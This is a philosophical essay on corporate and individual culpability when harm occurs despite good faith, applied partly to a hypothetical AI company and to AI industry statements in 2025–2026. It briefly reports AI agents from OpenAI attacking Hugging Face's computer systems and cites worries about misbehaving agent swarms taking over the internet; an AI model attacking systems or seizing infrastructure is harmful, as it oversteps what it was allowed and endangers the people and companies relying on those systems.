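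The hypothetical AI company with the honest tester is a clearer example, because a committee set its limit when judging a weaker model. Suppose the committee members have since left and nobody recorded their reasons. They made a sound decision about the model they knew, and the current staff had no particular reason to doubt the policy they followed.

The company did both. It adopted the limit and it applied the limit to the stronger model, although no single person did the two things. That continuity makes inherited habit, in my view of the four mechanisms, the best support for

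## The case that only people can be culpable

Individualists can accept that a company's rules outlast its staff, and that its files may contain the pieces of a warning nobody has put together, but they deny that this makes the company a wrongdoer. A badly laid out road junction can go on causing crashes long after its designers have died. People blame the designers, or the officials who ignored the crashes, rather than the junction, and if none of those people did anything wrong, they blame nobody.

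### Who performs a company's act

The best-known argument comes from Velasquez (1983), who holds in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* that an intentional act belongs to whoever originates it. An agent originates an act by forming the intention to perform it and then carrying out that intention with a body the agent directly controls. On this view, when an engineer releases a model, the act belongs to her and not to the company, which has no mind to form the intention and no body to carry it out.

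French would answer that her typing is also the company's act, because her role authorises it. On Velasquez's account, the company's rules only provide a second description of something that people did. A woman who hires an arsonist is guilty although she didn't light the fire, but she made the plan and spoke to the arsonist herself, whereas a company needs some person to do the hiring.

Velasquez sets aside negligence and omissions when he summarises this argument, but these are the most likely failures in a company full of careful people. If three teams each hold a warning and nobody compares the warnings, nobody intended that failure, so nobody originated it in his sense. An individualist then has to ask which person should have arranged the comparison, and if there was no such person, concludes that nobody was negligent.

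Velasquez also argues that calling a company responsible means that others may blame and punish it, which they can't do without hurting its members, some of whom may be innocent. But a court that jails a father hurts his children without blaming them. The harm to innocent members is a good reason to be careful about penalties, but a weaker reason to think that the company did nothing wrong.

In 2003 Velasquez again argued that his opponents reason badly. They infer that a company is an agent in addition to its members because it has features that no member has, such as being ninety years old. But a queue can be forty metres long although nobody in it is, and it is still only people standing in line. Velasquez thinks that when people say a company intends something, they speak as if it had a mind. They may be describing its behaviour, like a gardener who says that a plant wants water, or prescribing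 what its members should aim at, as founders do when they write a purpose into a company's charter.

A defender of corporate agency can accept the point about the queue, because List and Pettit argue from a company's ability to form judgments, keep them consistent and act on them, which no queue has. The charge of fallacy might also imply that people have no beliefs, since no single brain cell has any.

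The individualist's best answer is that employees are agents and brain cells aren't. A full account of what every employee believed, wanted and did seems to leave nothing for the company to contribute. List points out that explanations of what companies do have to treat them as agents. That is a good reason to keep talking about them that way, but it is a good reason to blame them only if blame requires nothing more than usefulness in explanations.

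David Rönnegard, another individualist, argues that companies lack autonomy, which his chapter *Summary of Why Corporate Moral Agency Is a Fallacy* (2015) calls the most crucial of three necessary conditions for moral agency. To be autonomous, a company would need intentions independent of its members', because only then could responsibility lie with the company instead of with them. In *Corporations Are Not People Too*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, he says that a company's decisions are inevitably made by one or more of its members. He gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which paid a fine of 550 million dollars for defrauding investors, and says that no disembodied entity had been telling its managers to steal.

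The committee that released a model against the wishes of all three members is a counterexample of sorts. Rönnegard could reply that the members still cast the votes, under a rule that people wrote. Autonomy might not be enough for culpability anyway. *Responsibility Unincorporated* (2019) accepts that companies can be autonomous agents but denies that they are morally responsible for anything.

### Talk about groups as talk about members

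People say that a company lied, or that a committee approved a release, and such sentences seem to be true. Individualists therefore need to explain how they can be true if the only agents are people. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig, whose *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) extends his theory to companies, begins with simpler sentences such as "The carpenters built a house". This can mean two things:

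- For every carpenter, there was a building of a house that he carried out. (Each built his own.)
- There was one building of a house, and every carpenter was among those who carried it out. (They built it together.)

In logical notation, the two readings differ in the order of their opening phrases. The first reading begins "for every *x* there is an *e*" (∀*x* ∃*e*) and the second begins "there is an *e* such that for every *x*" (∃*e* ∀*x*), where *x* is a carpenter and *e* is an event. Neither reading includes an agent called "the carpenters" that did any building of its own.

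Companies are more complicated because most employees do nothing towards, say, a public announcement. Ludwig explains these cases through roles. The members accept that when a spokesperson speaks in that role, her words count as the company's announcement, much as a lawyer's signature can count as her client's. On his account, the company has made an announcement, but every action involved was a person's.

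Seumas Miller, an Australian philosopher, gives a similar account in *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010). On his account, people act jointly when each does a part to reach a shared end, and joint actions can combine into a larger one. In an AI company, one team trains a model together, another tests it together, and both contribute to a release. Miller treats voting as a device that people use jointly. Ana, Ben and Chloe each wanted the vote to settle the matter, so the three of them released the model together by voting. Any responsibility they bear is joint, which for Miller means that each of them is responsible, together with the others.

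These translations weaken the inference from ordinary sentences that treat companies as agents to the conclusion that companies must be agents, but they don't show that companies aren't agents. A chemist can restate every sentence about water as one about molecules, but water still exists. Miller's account also works best for results that people aim at. In the committee's case, nobody aimed at serious harm, and an employee who needs the salary may not even share the aim of releasing the model.

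### A disaster without a culprit

According to individualism, if everyone at the hypothetical AI company, from the honest tester to the directors, did everything their role could fairly demand, then the harm had no culprit. It was a misfortune, or a failure of regulation because no law required an outside check.

The individualist view is easier to accept than it first sounds, because an individualist denies only that the company deserves blame. The victims may still deserve help, and the authorities may still have good reason to stop the company, just as they would close a bridge after an unforeseeable collapse.

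Blaming "a failure of regulation" doesn't identify a culprit either. A legislature is a group too, and its members may have voted in good faith on the evidence they had. On the individualist's own principles, the failure was culpable only if some official or legislator should have acted otherwise.

Some individualists find this conclusion incomplete and look for a further responsibility that people might bear. Salviato (2024), in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, concedes that blaming individuals is inadequate in three kinds of case: when the wrong is the unintended result of many people's acts, when company policy compels employees to commit it, and when an unethical culture produces it. He still denies that the company is morally responsible, because it lacks autonomy and because individuals are the ones who respond when people blame a company. He instead assigns "structural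 responsibility" to the people who design and maintain the arrangements that led to the wrong.

Salviato takes this model from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young mainly meant a duty to help change unjust arrangements, which she distinguished from guilt. If structural responsibility is such a duty, the good-faith staff may well have it, but it leaves nobody to blame for the disaster. If it involves blame, whoever maintained the arrangements wasn't blameless after all. But it is hard to see what the people who set the AI company's limit, for example, would be guilty of.

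### Whether the workforce belongs to the agent

Someone can reject corporate culpability without deciding whether groups have minds. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, notes that Ludwig denies there is any theoretical reason to posit an entity beyond a company's members. Strudler grants, for the sake of argument, that some groups are agents distinct from their members, but he argues that a large business corporation is never one of them.

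His main case is Volkswagen, whose engineers, under management's direction, fitted diesel cars with devices that recognised an emissions test and hid how much the cars polluted. If Volkswagen the agent is just its management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the management. For the blame to add anything, the agent has to include the wider workforce, most of whom fitted windscreens or served lunch and knew nothing about the devices.

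Strudler compares them to the crew of a captured ship. Three pirates enslave the crew, decide to sail south and turn the wheel while the crew are scrubbing the deck. The three pirates may form a group agent, but the crew took no part in the decision and authorised nobody to make it, so the agent that turned the ship can't include them.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that companies are agents others can converse with, and that any such agent is fit to be held responsible. A company's word means something only if its members stand behind what its spokespeople say. Ordinary employees are free to leave, and Pettit believes they are bound to the company in a way that a captive is not. Strudler doubts that most of them have committed themselves to standing behind the company's word. An electrician at Volkswagen agrees to take orders about wiring, but she hasn't promised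 to support the company's choice of tyres, let alone a fraud. Even someone who knowingly works for a firm that arms an oppressive government may protest against it at weekends and stay because she needs the money.

Strudler argues that French's chart of roles doesn't bind people together either. He imagines a chart for an organisation consisting of himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit a crime. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the other two haven't taken part. Real employment is more than a line on a chart, but Strudler thinks it is an arbitrary way to decide whose acts are the company's. When Gustav, who trims Volkswagen's trees, loses his job and comes back as a contractor, he does the same work under the same direction. It would be odd if his trimming were no longer an act of Volkswagen.

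The example of Gustav shows that a company has no sharp boundary. Neither does a city, yet it can still be true that a city has grown. An agent can also do something without every part of it contributing. When a man forges a cheque, his feet contribute nothing, yet the man is guilty, rather than his hand and brain. Strudler could fairly answer that an electrician, unlike a foot, has a point of view and may hate what the company is doing.

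Strudler's argument faces a more serious difficulty if it is used to clear an AI company. He says that blaming the company is redundant once people have blamed its management. But he has granted that a group of managers may be an agent distinct from the individual managers. If so, the leadership could be culpable as a group even if each leader acted in good faith. Strudler would then have moved the blame from the company to its management without explaining how a group can be culpable when its members are blameless. His argument does protect cleaners and contractors from being blamed for something they had no part in. It also supports his practical conclusion that prosecutors should stop charging corporations with crimes, but only if the group of managers is a better defendant than the company.

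The argument also depends on how a company treats its staff. Strudler assumes that large companies neither consult nor inform most of their workers about important decisions. He allows that Volkswagen might be an exception, because German law gives workers seats on company boards, though he doubts that this gives them much influence. The comparison with a pirate ship would be much weaker for an AI laboratory where most researchers had joined for its mission and argued about each release.

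### Whether blame needs something that can feel guilty

In 2015 executives of a Mitsubishi company apologised to James Murphy, an American whom the Japanese had captured in the Second World War and forced to work in the mines of the company's predecessor. LeBar (2019) observes that everyone present treated the forced labour as a grave wrong that Mitsubishi had done to Murphy and thousands of other prisoners. But LeBar warns against inferring too quickly from this that Mitsubishi is a moral agent. The executives who apologised hadn't run the mines seventy years earlier, and if the company itself was guilty, it is unclear what could have felt the guilt.

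According to Shoemaker (2019), companies seem responsible and blameworthy for harm, yet nobody can properly aim angry blame at them, and these two thoughts are hard to reconcile. People stay angry for a while, but their anger has no clear outlet and fades.

The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall distinguishes being a moral agent from being a fit target of blame. She argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it can't deserve blame unless it can feel guilt, which requires emotions. Since companies have no emotions, she concludes, they are not fit targets of blame. Her argument would defeat Pettit's case even if companies met all his conditions, because none of them requires feeling.

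Amy Sepinwall gives two reasons for tying blame to emotion. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, she writes that an agent has to imagine being on the receiving end to tell right from wrong, and that it draws on its own past experience to imagine this. Her second reason is that blame may partly consist in making its target feel bad, even physically, with a sinking feeling in the stomach. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she applies this to criminal law, which she thinks should make offenders recognise their wrongdoing in a deep, emotional way. But she also writes in INSEAD Knowledge that denying that companies are persons would make only a marginal difference to how people treat them.

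Defenders of corporate culpability have answered by focusing on what guilt does. A person who feels guilty believes that she broke a norm without excuse, wants to make amends and tries to act differently. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have states that play the same role. It can record the judgment that it did wrong, apologise, compensate its victims and change its rules.

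Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets out Christopher Thompson's objection to the view that companies can be culpable. When people blame a wrongdoer, they want him to care about the person he hurt as well as behave rightly. A company forms its attitudes by endorsing propositions, for example that prisoners suffered in its mines. Caring about one of those prisoners is an attitude towards a person, and Thompson thinks that no procedure can produce it. Piovarchy notes the possible reply that caring may consist in valuing something and acting accordingly. In this sense, a company might care about its workers if it buys them safety equipment at the expense of its long-term profits.

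Sylvia Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, goes further and argues that companies have emotions, which can pass to them from employees in the way that French thinks acts do. In her view, a chief executive's anger is also the company's when she berates an employee for failing to meet its standards, but not when she punches a manager who is sleeping with her husband. An employee's disgust at a sleazy beer advertisement stays private unless she expresses it in a meeting and the team discusses it, in which case it becomes part of the company's moral sense.

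Rich compares this to a football team, which scores with a player's foot. But the team scores because the rules of football count the player's kick as a goal, and no rule can make a company feel a pang. Rich is drawn to a theory that emotions are mainly judgments about what matters and don't require bodily pangs. A company could have emotions in that sense. Sepinwall would say that it still can't feel guilty, and the two would then be disagreeing about what guilt is.

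Rich has a better argument against Sepinwall's first reason, that knowing right from wrong requires emotion. Anger and greed often make people's judgment worse. Guilt is about the past, and can make someone avoid a subject instead of thinking about it. A company that reacts slowly and coolly may therefore judge some moral questions better than its members would. This doesn't answer Sepinwall's other reason, because a company could judge wisely and still be unable to be hurt by blame.

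In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that a company can't be conscious. He relies on integrated information theory, which holds that a system is more conscious the more information it carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. The people in a company exchange only words and files, so the company is far less integrated in this sense than any one of their brains. The theory is controversial, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious. List agrees with Sepinwall that companies feel nothing, but still thinks they can be culpable.

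Another way to avoid the dispute is to drop the demand for feeling. According to attributionists, someone is blameworthy when an action expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, that poisons a village's water and whose constitution prevents it from giving up profit to protect the environment. Although ACME can't take the villagers' suffering as a reason to stop, it can recognize that they will suffer and treat this as no reason at all. Piovarchy thinks the villagers blame it for treating their suffering this way.

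Piovarchy prefers this to de Haan's view, which traces the blame back to an earlier time when the company could have kept its moral capacity. He points out that the villagers are angry about the water, not about a past failure to maintain a procedure. Tracing can also exaggerate blame. It would make a person who tried heroin once, knowing the risk, fully to blame for everything they later did as an addict.

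Attributionism applies more easily to ACME than to a company of careful people. A limit that gave no weight to risks for outsiders would express contempt for them, even if no current employee felt any. The hypothetical AI company's limit, however, expressed real concern. An attributionist could blame the company for never checking whether the limit still protected people from stronger models, if that neglect showed that their safety counted for little in its decisions. But the neglect might equally have been an honest oversight, which would give an attributionist little to condemn.

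### What ordinary people ascribe to companies

Both sides appeal to common sense, and since 2008 psychologists and philosophers have tested what people think. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, in *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), asked people to rate sentences about a company called Acme on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". People found it natural to say that Acme intended to release a product or wanted to change its image, but much less natural to say that it was getting depressed or experiencing great joy. They also found it more natural to say that Acme was "upset" about something than that it was "feeling upset".

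Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery pointed out in 2009 that this last comparison wasn't fair, because one sentence gave a reason for being upset and the other didn't. Adam Arico found in 2010 that people accepted sentences about a group's feelings more readily when the sentences had some context. The same year, Bryce Huebner and colleagues compared people in the United States and Hong Kong and concluded that the reluctance to credit groups with experiences varies somewhat with culture.

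It also matters whether people mean the company or the people in it. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols reported in 2013 that people tend to take such sentences to be about the members, as Ludwig would predict. But Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) found that volunteers were sometimes willing to ascribe a belief or desire to a group that they would not ascribe to any of its members. Brain scans in a second experiment showed that the regions people use to think about other people's thoughts were about as active when they read about the minds of groups as when they read about those of individuals.

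In *The Group Knobe Effect* (2019), John Michael and András Szigeti studied whether people blame groups themselves. They adapted a 2003 experiment by Knobe, in which a company chairman starts a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care about its side effect on the environment. In Knobe's experiment, 82 per cent of people said that the chairman had brought the side effect about intentionally when it was harmful, but only 23 per cent said so when it was beneficial. Michael and Szigeti replaced the chairman with a group and found the same kind of asymmetry, both for intention and for blame and praise. It persisted when they worded the questions to rule out answers about the members individually. They concluded that ordinary people believe that groups themselves can be blameworthy.

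The experiments don't establish whether companies are culpable. If Sepinwall is right that blame requires guilt, a company doesn't become capable of guilt because most people in a survey blame it. Strudler admits that common sense is against him but says it is wrong. The experiments do suggest that some people who blame a company are really thinking of its managers and others are not, so neither individualists nor their opponents can assume that everyone means the same thing.

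The findings are more useful for predicting how people will react to blame and apologies. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found in 2015 that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, and that companies attract anger when they do harm but little sympathy when they suffer it. Simone Tang and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a company's punishment, and more receptive to its apology, when its chief executive was prominent, apparently because the executive made the company seem able to suffer. Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in 2012 that the more of a mind people attributed to a group, the less of one they attributed to its members, and the more responsible they held the group for what it did. People who blame "the company" may therefore be slower to ask what particular people inside it were thinking.

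## The case that someone inside the company is usually at fault

Sceptics about good faith would ask about the individual employees first. They can accept that a company might deserve blame of its own, but they doubt that many harmful companies employ only blameless people. They expect a patient investigator to find somebody who should have asked a question, pressed an objection or changed a rule.

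Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Blaming whoever is in charge condemns ministers for things they could not have known about, and blaming everyone lets the worst offenders hide among the rest. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the result, and whether she did so in ignorance or under compulsion. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens examined the problem in large organisations of all kinds and collected the excuses their members give: they were small cogs, they knew nothing, others did more, or they only followed orders.

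Erin Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, argues that group members' excuses work less often than they seem to. She accepts that some disasters seem to leave a responsibility gap. But she thinks people judge the members by too low a standard, because someone who acts as part of a group owes more care than they would if they acted alone.

In her example, a car manufacturer asks three engineers to review a cheaper ignition switch. One insists it is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is sure it is safe. Under company rules they vote, and the senior engineer writes a single report. An executive uses the report to assure the board that the switch is safe. The board has to defer to the executive, and it approves the switch by 9 votes to 1. Later the board triples production of the car. Other employees have doubts about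 the switch, but these never reach the board, and six drivers die.

Miller finds several people at fault for this disaster, though it looks as if no one is. The senior engineer didn't reconsider, although lives were at stake and his two colleagues had serious doubts. They didn't try to raise those doubts outside the official channel. Whoever designed the review let a majority of three people settle the matter, with no provision for dissent in the report or for an appeal. Anyone who knowingly kept that system going is also to blame.

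### Ignorance that comes from not asking

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but his ignorance doesn't excuse him, because he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals, as he should have.

The directors of the hypothetical AI company asked sensible questions and got truthful answers, but a sceptic would say they should also have asked which model the committee had in mind when it set the limit. Asking would have taken a few seconds, and an honest answer would have shown that the limit was out of date.

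Miller adds that the more people are at risk, the more a person has to look into the risk. A driver who buys one spare part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously. A purchasing manager who buys a million of them faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one will, so he has to investigate.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have raised a problem for this way of assigning blame. Suppose it never occurred to a director that safety limits go out of date. Then she also didn't know that she needed to ask whether they had. She is to blame for that ignorance only if it came from some earlier failure, and she may have been ignorant then too. Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when someone knowingly neglected a duty. Rosen thinks outsiders can rarely be confident that they have found such a moment.

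Miller wouldn't accept that the search has to go back so far. On her account, caring about other people includes thinking about how one's actions affect them. A healthy young bus passenger may be at fault for never noticing the old woman struggling to stand beside him. But an outdated limit is harder to notice than a woman in plain sight. After a disaster, the question nobody asked looks obvious, so an investigator needs evidence that careful people were asking it beforehand. The ferry trial collapsed partly for lack of such evidence.

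### Who has to repair the procedures

Miller compares an organisation to a child or a dangerous dog, which can't be relied on to take care by itself, so a parent or owner has to do it. In a company, she assigns this "caretaker" duty to the people who know how the procedures work and have the authority to change them.

Someone inside the company can be at fault without having foreseen the exact failure. Thompson argued that it is enough if an official should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely. An executive who splits safety testing among three teams can expect some warnings to get lost, even if she can't predict which, and she can appoint someone to compare the teams' warnings.

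The duty also grows with experience. Miller would excuse an airline for the first crash caused by an unexpected combination of faults, but if another aircraft crashes for the same reason, at that airline or elsewhere, somebody has probably been careless. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts a similar standard for his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). After AI agents from OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he wrote that every company building the most advanced AI should act as if the incident had happened to it. An executive at another company who read this and changed nothing would find it hard to claim that a later, similar incident was a surprise.

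Senior executives can't easily excuse themselves by saying they followed the procedure, because they could have rewritten it. Outsiders can also sue them personally, as Florida has done with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Researchers often know more about the danger than executives do, but have less power over it. Miller imagines an engineer called Heroic who votes against the ignition switch, keeps raising it with her superiors, writes to board members whose mail is screened, and publishes a warning online. The company demotes her. She has clearly done enough, but most researchers do less, and how much we can fairly expect of them in their role depends partly on how much speaking up would hurt them. An engineer isn't excused from reporting a fault just because a colleague would take over her work if she resigned.

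Bovens saw that employees can't carry this kind of responsibility unless they have the freedom to object. The Hill reported in 2024 that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except their companies. Such an agreement partly excuses a researcher's silence in public, but it also counts against the executives who required it.

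Miller does not blame anyone who knew nothing about a decision or how the company reached it, or anyone who could not have influenced either. A clerk in the post room probably meets both conditions. A cleaner who overhears the board's discussions meets only the second, because they know about the decision but can't change it.

A critic might answer that all of them, including the cleaner, were wrong to join such a dangerous business. Miller considers a comparison with someone who keeps a pet tiger and is to blame if it bites, however careful he was. She replies that tigers are dangerous and bring no benefit, whereas people don't condemn everyone who helps to make cars, though cars kill too. Much of the disagreement between an AI company's critics and defenders is about whether it is more like the tiger or the car, so her reply can't settle the matter for them.

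### Slight faults and a shared culture

Some faults aren't tied to a particular job. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), the American philosopher Larry May argued that people who share a harmful attitude can share responsibility for what it leads others to do. His main example was racism. Someone who shares racist attitudes but never attacks anybody may still help create a climate in which attacks are more likely.

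A careless attitude to danger can spread through a company in much the same way. One employee jokes about a cautious colleague, another praises a team for launching early, and several keep quiet in meetings because everyone else does. If this culture makes a disaster more likely, many people have contributed to it, including some who had nothing to do with the release. Salviato counts an unethical culture among the cases in which blaming individuals is inadequate, whereas May's view implies that more individuals should be blamed.

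Sceptics hope that these slight faults together account for the missing blame. Blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves, though Bovens noticed that the more people share responsibility for something, the less of it each seems to have. Cowton (2010), in *The moral status of the corporation*, takes up Steven Sverdlik's argument that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, although each answers only for his own acts. If two guards desert their posts and a prisoner escapes, neither is less to blame because the other left too.

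Small amounts of blame do not add up to a large one. Suppose that 1,000 employees each kept quiet about a minor doubt. Each deserves a mild reproach, and perhaps some deserve more, but together their faults do not amount to recklessness, just as a thousand parking offences do not amount to manslaughter. Recklessness requires someone to have recognised a substantial risk and taken it. If each employee saw only a small part of the danger, their slight faults may be numerous enough to match the harm without anyone having been reckless.

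### What good faith excuses

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford opened *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about the ship by reflecting that it has survived many storms and that Providence will look after the families on board. He watches it leave with a light heart and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held that the man was guilty of the deaths although he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

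Clifford's shipowner is wrong about a fact. His belief would have excused him if he had formed it honestly, after a proper inspection. Someone who recognizes a risk but believes it is worth taking is in a different position. A man who drives at twice the speed limit because he thinks catching a flight matters more than the risk to pedestrians may be sincere, but he is aware of the risk. Whether he is reckless depends on whether the risk was justified. Catching a flight doesn't justify it, though getting a dying child to hospital might.

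An engineer who honestly thinks her company's models are safe can plead ignorance, provided she has checked as carefully as her job demands. Her chief executive can't if he has told the public that the technology might cause a catastrophe, so he has to defend the decision to go ahead.

### What leaders and staff have said about the risk

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly with AI at 25 per cent. The following January, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He also said in the essay that he didn't mean to present such harms as certain or even likely. That qualification doesn't answer a charge of recklessness, because a risk can be substantial even when the harm is well short of likely.

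In his September 2026 essay, he was more specific, worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless" and that companies must slow down. This shows that the head of a leading company was aware of a grave risk from the industry's work, including his own company's, though not that he thought any particular Anthropic model was that dangerous. But the only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was to admit outside evaluators. He left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments, so he seems to have accepted, for now, a faster pace than he thought prudent.

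Some readers doubt that such warnings are sincere. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of a sale of shares. Anthropic had suggested a way to slow AI development a few months earlier, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, 2026). If the critics are right, the warnings are poor evidence of what executives believe, but an executive who exaggerates a danger to sell shares isn't acting in good faith either.

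On 28 July 2026, a group of employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatories that day, of whom 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

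The signatories acknowledged "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, so none of them can later claim not to have considered it. The letter is weaker evidence that they thought their current work was wrong, because they asked for the means to slow down in future, not for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder found that they also disagreed with one another, based on comments some of them left. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one of the starkest comments, in which Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the world is "locked in a deadly race". Outsiders can't infer from the letter what employees who didn't sign believe.

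The signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This reads like an excuse offered in advance. It may be a fair one for a researcher who can't set her company's pace, but it is weaker for the executives who signed, since they can. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

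People who resign have less reason to soften what they say. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced his departure in January 2025 and said that the pace of AI development terrified him. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which suggests that he meant it. A resignation is evidence of what one person feared, but it doesn't show that the colleagues who stayed were wrong to disagree, or that managers had heard the same warning, unless the employee gave it to them before leaving.

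All these statements concern AI in general. A surgeon who says that heart operations are dangerous hasn't admitted knowing that today's patient has a clotting disorder. To show that someone was reckless about a particular release or test, an investigator has to find out what that person knew about it, so it matters what OpenAI's staff knew in 2026 before the attack on Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends going ahead. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can lead its rivals to copy its precautions. He thinks Anthropic can in this way make the world safer than it would be without the company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

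To see what this defence needs, suppose that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent if Anthropic didn't exist. If its example lowers the chance to 8 per cent, Amodei is working on something very dangerous but makes everyone safer. If its success spurs its rivals on and the chance rises to 11 per cent, he has made things worse while trying to help. Nobody can measure these chances, so the charge of recklessness depends on whether it was reasonable to expect the risk to fall.

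In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. A convenient belief can be true, but Clifford's shipowner shows why anyone who holds one should check it with special care. Amodei does have some evidence. He says that when recruits tell rival companies which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, the rivals take more interest in those practices. This supports the claim that companies copy one another's precautions, but not that the overall risk has gone down.

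### When the search finds nobody

In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees report that a committee can make a decision for which no member is responsible, but only under very restrictive conditions. This supports the sceptics, at least for committees. A large company can be a harder case, because its staff may not know that they are all contributing to one decision.

In one of Miller's own examples, it is hard to find an individual who is seriously at fault. A dozen pilots destroy a town and kill thousands of civilians because a typing error tripled their bomb loads. The officer who should have checked the order had suddenly fallen ill, fog hid the damage, and the enemy had jammed the pilots' radios. Miller thinks the pilots may well be blameless. That leaves the typist, who made a tiny slip, and whoever failed to arrange for a second person to check the order.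 Perhaps that person was careless, but it would be strange to call him reckless.

The sceptic can always raise the standard of care and say that someone should have foreseen the illness or planned for the fog. If the standard is high enough, someone will always have fallen short of it, but falling short will no longer show that anyone behaved badly. Miller tries to prevent this by demanding only what can reasonably be expected of a person in that position. She then has to accept that in some disasters everyone will have met that standard.

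She also objects to blaming the company for whatever remains. She argues that a company can't feel moral pressure unless its members do, so the blame must pass to them, including people like Heroic. List holds that a group's responsibility is not reducible to that of its members, so he doesn't need to divide it among them. Miller would answer that nobody then has a reason to put things right. But a company's directors can have a duty to repair what the company did, and can deserve blame if they neglect it, even if they weren't at fault for the original harm.

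## The case for blaming companies without calling them moral agents

Defenders and critics of corporate culpability mostly agree that a company must be a moral agent to deserve blame, but disagree about whether any company is one. Other writers think the requirements for blaming a company are less strict. Some require less than moral agency, some redefine it, and some consider only what the blame achieves.

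An example helps to compare these views. A week after the hypothetical AI company's model does serious harm, the chief executive apologises on television in the company's name. She promises that every worrying test result will now reach the directors. Everyone at the company acted in good faith, so she isn't apologising for anybody's personal fault. Viewers may wonder whether the company is sorry or only wants to protect its sales.

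### Whose view an apology expresses

Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, argues that people can rightly blame a company because it takes moral positions of its own. A moral position is a view about how much others matter, expressed in words or actions. In her example, an online retailer called Atlantis spends so little on safety that its warehouse workers injure their backs. The directors may all care about safety, but if each votes for two areas to invest in and too few choose safety, the company still treats its workers' health as unimportant.

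Hormio calls such a company a moral actor rather than a moral agent. A moral agent can recognise a new moral concern, such as a new kind of bullying, and work out how to respond. A company can't write that ability into its procedures, so it relies on its members. But the members think about moral questions in their roles and with the company's aims in mind, so the position they reach belongs to the company. Hormio thinks people can hold companies fully responsible, despite the legal scholar Joel Bakan's comparison of the modern company to a psychopath, which might suggest expecting less of companies morally. Bakan made the comparison because the law lets companies pursue profit so single-mindedly.

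A language can also carry an outlook that belongs to no particular speaker, such as in its insulting words for foreigners, yet nobody blames the language. Hormio can answer that a company responds to argument. She contrasts a company with a stone with a moral message written on it, which nobody can persuade of anything. This answer makes her moral actor hard to distinguish from Pettit's moral agent, which also relies on its members to raise moral questions. The main difference is that Hormio thinks a full moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons, which only the members can do.

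Hormio's view of the apology would therefore depend partly on what the company's people feel. She discusses a company that discovers it has polluted a river, apologises and pays for the damage. If it does so only because it has a policy of looking green, and no member feels guilty on its behalf, she thinks it has admitted causing the pollution but hasn't really apologised. The AI company's apology would be genuine only if some of its people felt guilt in their roles and reconsidered how much risk the company may impose on others. They could feel this guilt without being at fault themselves, much as people can feel guilty about what their country did before they were born. The company would also have to keep its promise, since Hormio judges a company's values partly by what it fails to do.

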